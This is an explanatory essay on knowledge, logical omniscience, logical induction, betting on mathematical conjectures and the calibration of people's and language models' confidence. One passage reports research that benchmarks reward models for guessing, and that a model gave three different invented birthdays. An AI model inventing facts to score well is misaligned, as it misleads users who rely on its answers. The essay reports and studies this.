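Even perfect reliability may not be enough for knowledge. In the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example, a man reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading wanders at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. The man is right every time, in every similar situation, and the thermometer carries plenty of information about the room. But he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the room is following the thermometer instead of the thermometer following the room. An examiner who only counted right answers would miss this, but one who could stop the helper and change the temperature by hand would discover it at once.

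The table gives the verdicts with a threshold of 40/41 for bets and credences, and with no requirement about similar situations.

| Case | Answering account | Betting account | Threshold view | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate writes "1603" in a panic | Knows if she has to name a year; does not if she may say "Not sure" | Does not know | Does not know, unless the credence she would have when calm counts | Most people in the experiment said she knows; philosophers disagree |
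| A ticket holder expects to lose, and does | Knows if she would say "It will lose" | Knows | Knows | Does not know |
| The navigator refuses to risk $1 million to win $1 | Knows | Knows, since she would accept a small bet at 40 to 1 | Knows | Disputed |
| A man reads the right time from a stopped clock | Knows | Knows | Knows | Does not know |

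## Knowing mathematics

It is hard to test whether someone believes a theorem only by luck, because a theorem is never false. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock, by contrast, would have been wrong ten minutes later. Some accounts also imply that people know far more mathematics than they do.

duck_master pointed out one such difficulty in the comment on Flint's post that proposed the tests of answers and bets. duck_master woke that day with no idea what 384384 × 20201 was, then learned from a calculator that it was 7764941184. But the rules of multiplication, which duck_master had known since childhood, already determined every digit. The standard theories of knowledge and probability imply that duck_master learned nothing from the calculator, which seems obviously wrong.

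### Every theorem at once

In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible. Suppose she knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Both are true in all those worlds, so ψ is true in all of them too, and she knows ψ. Halpern and Pucella write this as

(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ,

where K means "the agent knows that", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". Repeating the step takes her from the axioms of arithmetic to the product of any two numbers, and to every other theorem that follows from those axioms, however long the proof. This is logical omniscience. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected, as Aaronson reports, that a theory with this consequence can't account for people thinking about facts they already know, which is most of what philosophers do.

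Probability theory has the same problem. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it could not have been false, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its denial. Either way, she is certain of the right answer without calculating. So if we use ideal credences in the threshold view, everyone knows all of mathematics.

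The Dutch book argument makes this problem worse. Suppose that, before using the calculator, duck_master would have paid $3 for a ticket worth $10 if the product was more than 8 billion. That ticket cannot win, so a bookmaker with a calculator could sell it and make a certain $3. Carol, whose prices for two events and their combination did not fit together, could have found her mistake by adding two numbers, but duck_master could have avoided the loss only by working out the product or refusing to bet. As the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can exploit anyone who lacks a single logical fact the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe.

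A theory of rational choice based on these probabilities leads to bad decisions. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. He should obviously read it. But the standard theory treats Watson as already certain of the solution, so reading the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

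### The factors of 1591

The answering account works for duck_master's product. Before using the calculator, duck_master would have answered "I don't know" when asked for the product, and afterwards would have given the right number. But the account's result can depend on the wording of the question.

Aaronson takes an example from Stalnaker. Most people who are comfortable with arithmetic can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, because

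(40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 40² − 3² = 1600 − 9 = 1591.

If we ask the same people for the prime factors of 1591, they probably can't say. They could try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but the first that works is 37, the twelfth prime. Yet 43 and 37 are prime, so in a sense both questions concern the same fact. It is unclear whether someone who can answer only the first knows the factors of 1591.

duck_master's definition requires a "suitably phrased question". The first question gets a right answer, but it also supplies the factors. If we allow such questions, people know the factors of any number they could check by multiplying, including numbers they have never thought about. If we don't, we need a rule for which wordings give too much away. Stalnaker's deeper worry was that we want to use people's answers to find out what they know when nobody is asking. Here the answers point in different directions,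 so they don't reveal a single state of knowledge that was there all along.

Aaronson gives a similar example about a four-year-old. If we ask her whether addition is commutative (whether x + y always equals y + x), she won't understand the question. But if we show her a stack of books and ask whether changing the order would make it taller, she probably won't think it would.

### Families of questions

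Aaronson suggests looking at which large families of questions a person can answer quickly, rather than at single questions. Most people know a fast method for multiplying, so they can answer any question of the form "Is a × b equal to c?" Nobody has published a fast method for finding the prime factors of large numbers on an ordinary computer. This explains why someone can confirm the product but not find the factors. Similarly, the child has a method that gives the right answer for any particular x and y, but cannot yet deal with a statement about all numbers.

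A method is "fast", or efficient, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. If we factor a number by trying every possible divisor, adding just two digits can make the work ten times as long. Cleverer factoring methods exist, but the work they require still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

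Aaronson uses the same distinction to explain what mathematicians mean by a "known" prime. In 2011, the largest known prime was

p = 2^43,112,609 − 1.

Naming "the first prime larger than p" would not beat the record, because nobody would accept it as a known prime. The phrase does pick out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a program is guaranteed to find it because there is always a prime between any whole number greater than 1 and its double. According to Aaronson, it doesn't count as known because we have a fast method for getting from the expression 2^k − 1 to the digits of the number, but no method that is provably as fast for finding the next prime.

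He points out a curious consequence of this explanation. According to Cramér's conjecture, the gaps between neighbouring primes are always fairly small. A proof of the conjecture would show that searching upwards from p is efficient, so "the first prime larger than p" would count as a known prime even if nobody had worked out its digits. That is odd, but no odder than saying that duck_master knows the product of two numbers that duck_master could easily multiply.

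Omniscience might seem to return when we consider methods. If someone can compute f and g efficiently, she can presumably also compute f + g, and f applied to the result of g. If we credit her with everything she could build this way, she might end up able to compute anything.

Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that this does not happen. His axioms, in Aaronson's version, start with simple operations such as adding, multiplying, counting the binary digits of a number and changing one of them. They also let us pair the results of two efficient methods, feed the result of one into another, or repeat a method many times if it never makes its input longer. Another axiom lets us lengthen numbers by a limited amount to make room for longer calculations. Raising one number to the power of another is not a basic operation, because writing down the result can take an exponential number of digits.

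We can build everything that is efficient in the technical sense from these axioms, and nothing else. So we can credit an agent with all the consequences of her know-how without making her omniscient. For example, if no fast method of factoring exists, she won't get one by combining Cobham's steps, however many she uses.

### Three objections

One of the three objections Aaronson raises to his own proposal is that an agent who already has every method that Cobham's axioms generate seems to have no efficient methods left to learn. He replies that she may be able to compute something without knowing that she can, perhaps because she has never noticed that a method she uses would also solve a different problem. We would then need an account of what she knows about her methods, and that account could again imply that she is omniscient. He still counts his proposal as progress because it explains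 some ignorance without any such account. For example, people may fail to find the factors of a huge number simply because there is no fast way to do it.

Another difficulty is that a question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "Is N composite?", which people find hard for large N, and also to the same family restricted to numbers ending in 0, which is trivial. Aaronson suggests that a person knows the answer if she has a fast method for some family that includes the question and recognises that the question belongs to it. This fits the example well, since she can answer once she notices the final 0. But recognising that a question belongs to a family is itself knowledge about a single question, and the families were meant to explain that kind of knowledge.

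The last objection concerns questions of limited size. No efficient method exists for playing perfect chess on boards of every size, which explains why nobody can do it on all of them. But real chess uses an eight-by-eight board. Aaronson estimates that working out perfect play on that board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Because this number is fixed, the technical definition classes the task as efficient. He replies that results about problems of growing size have usually been a good guide to what is practical, though nobody fully understands why.

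He concludes that complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he doesn't know whether a solution is possible. The theory does give a good account of the limiting case in which questions grow without bound.

### Ignorance of a single conjecture

No one knows whether Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes is true. Parikh argues that computational difficulty can't explain our ignorance of a single conjecture like this, because if it is true, some sound system has it as an axiom and proves it immediately. In his view, difficulty can matter only for infinite families of questions. He adds that lack of awareness doesn't explain our ignorance either, since we already know of the conjecture.

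A defender of Aaronson could choose a better family. In 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could check every string of that length, but there are about 2ⁿ of them if each symbol is a 0 or a 1, and for n = 1,000 the search would take longer than stars last. The question of whether there is a fast method for all such problems is now called the P versus NP problem. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that there isn't one.

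If they are right, someone can know the axioms and still have no practical way to find out which statements have short proofs. Whether Goldbach's conjecture has a short proof is one case of this problem, so it is at least not surprising that we don't know if the conjecture is true. Fermat's Last Theorem is another case, but mathematicians know that it is true. To explain the difference, we have to mention what people have tried and found, as well as how hard the problem is in general.

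### Knowing for one purpose and not another

Elga and Rayo start from the individual person's state of mind. We would like to require people to respect obvious steps in reasoning without requiring them to see everything that follows. For example, someone who understands the word "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Dropping the laws of probability and letting Watson give any credence to any sentence would make room for ignorance, but it would also allow this mistake.

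If a person has only one credence for each sentence, that turns out to be impossible. Suppose each sentence in the chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously implies the next, and write q(A) for her credence in A. If she respects each step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), and she has also respected the step from the first sentence to the last. A long proof is just such a chain. Anyone who respected all its small steps at once would therefore be at least as confident of the theorem as of the axiom it started from.

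Elga and Rayo's solution is to give a person several sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances. For example, two people might be trying to think of a six-letter English word that ends in MT. One writes DREAMT and the other is stuck. Both know the word and would spell it correctly in an essay, but only one can access that information to solve the puzzle. To describe the person who is stuck, we need what Elga and Rayo call an access table, which lists different circumstances and the probabilities that guide her in each. Her choices are rational if they make sense given the probabilities for the circumstances she is in.

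On this view, a person is logically competent if, in each situation, she sees the obvious connections between the sentences she is attending to. She doesn't have to see all obvious connections in one situation. Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he had invented, and each simple consequence of its axioms was available to him when he thought about it. But the combination of consequences that produced a contradiction became available to him only when he read Bertrand Russell's 1902 letter.

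The theory also describes how someone can learn by thinking. In another of their stories, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S means "it is sunny" and W means "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

At first, Watson thinks the sentence might be true. He then works through it in parts. The first bracket is true exactly when S is, and the last is true exactly when W is. The middle part rules out both being true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. As he attends to each part, the logical information it makes obvious becomes available in all his later thinking, and by the end his credence in the sentence is 0. He declines the bet. Elga and Rayo evaluate the decision to think before answering like any other choice, by its likely benefits and drawbacks.

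The theory implies that people have the information about the factors of 1591 for the purpose of checking a product, but lack it for the purpose of finding the factors. There may be no further fact about whether they know the factors. This seems to me to describe the case correctly, but it makes "does she know it?" an incomplete question about almost anything. The theory also needs a way to decide which circumstances to list in its table. With too many rows, the table becomes a list of everything the person would do, and Elga and Rayo accept that it would then explain very little.

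Even Elga and Rayo's simplified model requires more than most people can manage. Suppose a poker player is about to receive a card and wonders whether it will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. Her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. The model requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. Elga and Rayo credit the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci with this example and agree that a reasonable person might not see the answer immediately.

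### A market in theorems

If credences in theorems can be below 1, people can bet on theorems, and we need a standard for judging their bets. In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker versions of the usual rules. For example, we could require a person to be at least as confident of B as of A only once she has established that A implies B. In "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004), Haim Gaifman required credences to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, and Elga and Rayo drew on his idea. But rules of this kind don't determine how confident someone should be of a conjecture before anyone has proved it.

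Garrabrant and colleagues answered with a theory they call logical induction. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. For every sentence φ there is a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell at its own price. If its price for φ on day n is

Pₙ(φ) = 0.5,

anyone may buy or sell a share in φ that day for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a program that searches for proofs slowly adds to a list of established theorems. The reasoner's task is to price the theorems correctly before the program reaches them.

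The traders in this market are programs. Each buys and sells in response to the day's prices, and must work out what to do efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. To see how a trader is doing, we add its cash to the value of its shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with what the theorem-proving program has proved so far. If a trader paid 30 cents for a share in an open conjecture, it may be 70 cents up or 30 cents down. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit over time while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

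This is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. The bookmaker with a calculator makes $3 from duck_master and no more, so duck_master's ignorance of one product doesn't break the weaker rule. A logical inductor would break that rule if it made mistakes that an efficient trader could keep profiting from.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can, in principle, carry out a procedure that meets this standard. For any one trader, one can find prices at which that trader has nothing worth buying or selling. The procedure combines more and more traders into one, and each day sets prices that leave this combined trader with nothing to gain.

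Several results follow, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017):

- The price of every sentence settles down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 for ever, making 20 cents each time.
- The prices that the market approaches obey the laws of probability, so every provable theorem ends up at 1.
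- If a sentence has no proof, its price approaches something less than 1, and if it has no disproof, its price approaches something more than 0.
- Suppose an efficient method generates an endless series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then the price of φₙ on day n gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows, even if the program needs far longer than n days to prove it.

The last result is the most important for an account of knowledge. A program that priced every sentence at 0 until it saw a proof would also get the theorems right in the end, but it would never anticipate one. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many results without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy would have had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it. A market that kept pricing such results low would lose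 money to a trader that bought each one and waited for the proof.

A logical inductor can also handle sentences about itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. A price clearly below 0.5 would make the sentence true and its shares underpriced, while a price clearly above 0.5 would make them worthless. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 0.5, and predicting whether it will be above or below 0.5 becomes harder.

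### From the limit to a particular day

We can't use any of these results to predict what a logical inductor's price for a given theorem will be tomorrow. We could replace its prices for the first million days with random numbers and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader could make an unlimited profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known guarantees about how quickly prices improve are poor and that their procedure uses its resources inefficiently. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

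On the betting account, a logical inductor will eventually know every provable theorem, because the theorem's price will pass any threshold below 1 and stay above it. This is omniscience again, but it is much easier to accept because it takes unlimited time. We can't use the theory to determine whether a system knows this afternoon that 384384 × 20201 = 7764941184, so we would have to look at the price.

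A true sentence can also have a high price without being known. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, then for large n a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. It should likewise give about 99% to the claim that the nth digit and the next one are not both 7s. This probability is above 40/41, so whenever the claim is true, the betting account and the threshold view both imply that the inductor knows it. But the inductor knows it no better than someone with a lottery ticket knows that the ticket will lose. In mathematics, people normally expect a proof or a reliable calculation before they call something known, and no threshold below 1 captures that requirement.

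### Who settles a bet on the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. In the comment on Flint's post, duck_master imagined letting the all-knowing judge settle a bet on it, and gave a 70% probability that it is true, 20% that it is false and 10% that it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Independent means that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. duck_master said that the figures were made up and only meant to illustrate a lack of knowledge. The three options overlap, because if the hypothesis is independent of ZFC, it is true.

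We can see why from a version of the hypothesis that the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

for every whole number n from 1 upwards. For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so 12 passes narrowly.

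If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some number fails this test. Calculating both sides accurately enough for that number would show that it fails, and ZFC is more than strong enough to turn the calculation into a proof. So if the hypothesis is false, ZFC refutes it, which means that if ZFC does not refute it, it is true. (This assumes that ZFC is consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything.) Parikh makes the same observation about Goldbach's conjecture, which a single even number would refute.

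If we take duck_master's figures literally, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from them. A ticket that pays $10 if the hypothesis is true would cost $7, and one that pays $10 if it is false would cost $2. The bookmaker could buy both from duck_master for $9 and collect $10 either way. The figures make better sense as probabilities that ZFC proves the hypothesis, refutes it or does neither. On that reading, duck_master's probability that the hypothesis is true should be 70% + 10% = 80%, still well below the 95% that duck_master was unwilling to reach.

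Without an all-knowing judge, the ticket on independence would be very hard to settle. ZFC can prove that if the Riemann hypothesis is independent of ZFC, it is true. If ZFC also proved that the hypothesis was independent, it would prove the hypothesis, which would then not be independent. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove independence. Mathematicians might use stronger axioms to prove independence, but they would then have proved the hypothesis too.

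*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a judge pays only when someone produces a proof, the market would set prices for whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. If the Riemann hypothesis were independent of ZFC and the judge accepted only proofs from ZFC, neither the ticket for it nor the ticket against it would ever pay. The two prices could then reasonably add up to less than $10, as duck_master's do.

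Logical induction avoids this by the way it values a trader's shares. In every assignment of "true" and "false" used in the valuation, a share in a sentence and a share in its denial are together worth exactly $1, even if no proof ever arrives. Their prices therefore add up to 1 in the limit. But suppose the Riemann hypothesis is independent of ZFC, and an inductor learns only from ZFC's theorems. The price of a share in the hypothesis would then approach a number strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor would never become certain of the hypothesis, even though it would be true.

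Such a price is hard to interpret as a bet. If nobody will ever settle a ticket, a person who cares only about money should sell it for a penny, however sure she is that the sentence is true. To get a price that reflects her confidence, we have to ask what she would pay if a judge could see the truth directly. This question makes sense for the Riemann hypothesis, because each whole number either passes Lagarias's test or fails it. Whether it makes sense is less clear for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that Gödel and Paul Cohen showed to be independent of ZFC. Some philosophers think the continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false, and if they are right, even an all-knowing judge could only return the stakes.

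## Do answers, bets and stated probabilities agree?

If answers, bets and stated probabilities reflect a single credence, they should agree whenever the person or machine has no reason to mislead. Economists have long tested this with people, and computer scientists now run similar tests on language models.

### When people already know the probability

It is usually hard to tell whether people report their true credences, because nobody else knows what they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling students the correct probability. In each round, the experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them how likely they thought red was. Students only had to repeat that number to be accurate.

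The students could win $8 under the binarized scoring rule, which resembles the quadratic rule but changes the chance of winning a prize instead of the size of a payment. Someone who reports a probability q for red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. Since there is only one prize to win or miss, a student's attitude to risk shouldn't matter. If the true chance of red is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives

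0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84,

or an 84% chance of the prize. Reporting 0.7 gives 83%, and reporting 0.5 gives 75%.

Danz and colleagues told everyone that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. They also showed one group of 60 students the exact chances of winning for each possible report, while another 60 saw no figures. Students who saw the figures misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in the other group. Only 15% of them were accurate in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw no figures.

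Most of the extra errors were towards 50%. When the right number wasn't 50%, 28.3% of the reports from students who saw the figures were too close to 50%, compared with 5.8% from those who didn't. Reporting a 70% chance of red instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, so it seems to trade a small loss for a larger gain. One student stuck to 50% at first because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways". A calculator that combined the two chances into one reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. In another group, students saw their chances only after each round, and their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

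*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it uses the original data, and testing a new group of students would have been a stronger check. The students all had an obvious number to report, and most reported it when they saw no payment figures. So the payment scheme distorted their reports, and the extra errors don't suggest that they lacked a credence.

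This kind of distortion matters most for knowledge, which requires a credence near 1. A student who is 99% sure but reports 89% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and raises the chance of winning if the answer is wrong from 2% to 21%. But a credence of 0.89 corresponds to odds of only about 8 to 1, so an examiner who requires odds of 40 to 1 would wrongly conclude that the student did not know.

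Danz and colleagues found that the distortion can also change a study's conclusions when participants have to form their own beliefs. They repeated a well-known experiment on competition, in which people add up numbers and choose between being paid by results and entering a tournament. When participants weren't shown how much they could earn for reporting their beliefs, men were more overconfident than women about their rank, which helped explain why more men chose the tournament. When participants were shown the amounts, the gap in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

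### Paid and unpaid reports

Both groups of students could win money for accuracy, so the experiment does not show that paying people makes them less honest. Danz and colleagues cite three studies from 2010 to 2015 in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and others in which payment rules that reward honesty in theory did better than rules that don't. Researchers judge such reports by how close they are to actual outcomes or known probabilities, how consistent they are with one another, and how well they match people's actions.

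More recent evidence is less favourable to elaborate payment rules. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, compared such rules with asking people online what they thought, without paying for accuracy. It found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods did not always produce better data. One compromise is to pay for accuracy, tell people that honesty gives them the best chance of earning the payment, and show the formula only to those who ask. Danz and colleagues did this with the group that saw no figures, and only one of its 60 members asked.

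### Calibration

Nobody can tell a language model its true credence the way Danz and colleagues told students the chance of a red urn, so researchers usually compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives.

A common measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence. In each group, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and then averages these gaps across all the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.5, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is

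0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can have a low calibration error and still report confidence figures that aren't useful. If it is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its reports don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

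Two calibrated measures can also disagree about every question. Suppose one measure gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, while another gives half of them 0.9 and the rest 0.3. If 90% of the answers given 0.9 are right and 30% of those given 0.3 are right, then 60% are right overall and both measures are calibrated. We have to compare them question by question to find out whether they measure the same state.

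### One answer, several levels of confidence

Apart from offering bets, researchers mainly use the three methods Keeling and Street discussed. Token confidence is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, stated confidence is the figure the model gives when asked, and repetition is how often repeated attempts produce the same answer. For an answer of several tokens, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of their probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its token confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

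In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models could partly judge what they knew, since they were more confident when they were right. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) summarises this result and notes that the models' self-assessment was imperfect. Later studies reached conflicting conclusions about which measure of confidence was best.

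One reason for the conflict is that token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five openly available models had given to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the original request, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

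The change also affected how well token confidence ranked the answers. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence did worse than that after the bare question (0.568) and better after the original request (0.757). The better measure clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Most of this shift came from changing the instruction, and asking only for a short guess produced much of it. A model given a bare question may be about to answer in a full sentence, which makes it unlikely to begin with a name alone, even if the sentence would go on to give the same name. Token confidence therefore depends on both how confident the model is in a claim and how likely it is to use those particular words.

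Stated confidence has different faults. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) give nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Using words instead of numbers can add another error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret expressions of probability as meaning higher probabilities than people usually do. A reader could therefore misjudge a model's confidence even if its internal probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

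How often a model repeats an answer may not measure its credence. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely, and who has to answer "rain" or "no rain", will say "rain" every time. But repetition can help predict errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 difficult science questions. The rank correlation with being right (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.31 for repetition, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer. With only 50 questions, these differences are too uncertain to rank the methods. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got nearly all of the answers wrong. It stated a usable confidence for only 3 problems, with an average of 0.92.

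Training can improve several measures at the same time, but this does not show that they have a common source if one is calculated from another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the calibration error of a measure based on repetition from 17.62% to 9.67% on familiar kinds of questions. This measure averages the confidence that the model states across the attempts that agree. The training improved the stated figures, so their average would improve too.

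### Turning a question into a bet

Most tests of language models count right answers and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher than one that admits its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards models for inventing facts. Of ten well-known tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

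They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and marking it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. If c is the model's confidence in its best answer, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Adding ct to both sides gives c > t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

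This marking scheme turns every answer into a bet that risks t/(1 − t) points to win 1. The bet's implied probability is t, so a test with duck_master's odds of 40 to 1 would have a target of 40/41 and deduct 40 points for a mistake. Such a test combines the answering and betting accounts, because the system has to produce the answer itself and stake points on it. It also removes the choice that made Kate's case ambiguous, since someone in her position would know how many points a wrong guess would lose.

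Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for any confidence target, it answers when its confidence is above the target and otherwise says it doesn't know. An examiner can check this by changing the target and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. When it had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right. They then let it decline to answer and warned it that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. It got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%.

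Under Kalai and colleagues' penalties, these results give the following scores per 100 questions. A model that always answers "I don't know" would score 0.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score when GPT-4o had to answer | Score when it could decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63.7 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 27.4 | 16.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −45.2 | −10.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −263.0 | −90.6 |

Declining helped once the penalty for mistakes was large, but at a target of 0.75 GPT-4o would still have done better by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4o hadn't been told about these penalties. In another part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o the target and varied it from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the target rose, but it declined too often. On questions where its token confidence, after a correction for calibration, was 80%, it should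 have answered at any target below 80%, but it was already declining half the time at a target of about 46%.

GPT-4o is now an old model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested more recent models with penalties for errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the penalties much more closely.

### Offering the same decision in different forms

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number could predict all of a model's answers and decisions about an uncertain claim. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate requests, some for a probability and others for a decision.

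Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. One request was to act if the probability was above one third. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third was a bet that won 2 points if the claim was true and lost 1 if it was false. The threshold for acting in the last two is also one third, from 1/(1 + 2). A model that has one credence in the claim and decides on that alone should therefore respond the same way to all three.

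For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimated a single hidden credence from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together.

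Weaker models were less consistent, and the wording of a decision affected them more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when given a threshold. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, which would not be irrational. But it would still make their bets a poor guide to their credences, as it does with people.

These bets all required fairly low credences, from 5% to about 33%. The betting account depends on bets that require high credences, where an agent risks a lot to win a little, and a model that is consistent at 20% might not distinguish 95% from 99%. So the experiment supports the idea that capable models have something like credences, but it doesn't test whether those credences and the models' bets would agree about what the models know.

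In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models use in decisions but leave out of their stated probabilities. For example, a model might give two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but, in separate conversations, diagnose only one of them with it. If patients like the one it diagnosed turn out to have the disease more often than patients like the other, its decisions reflect information about them that the 30% figure does not.

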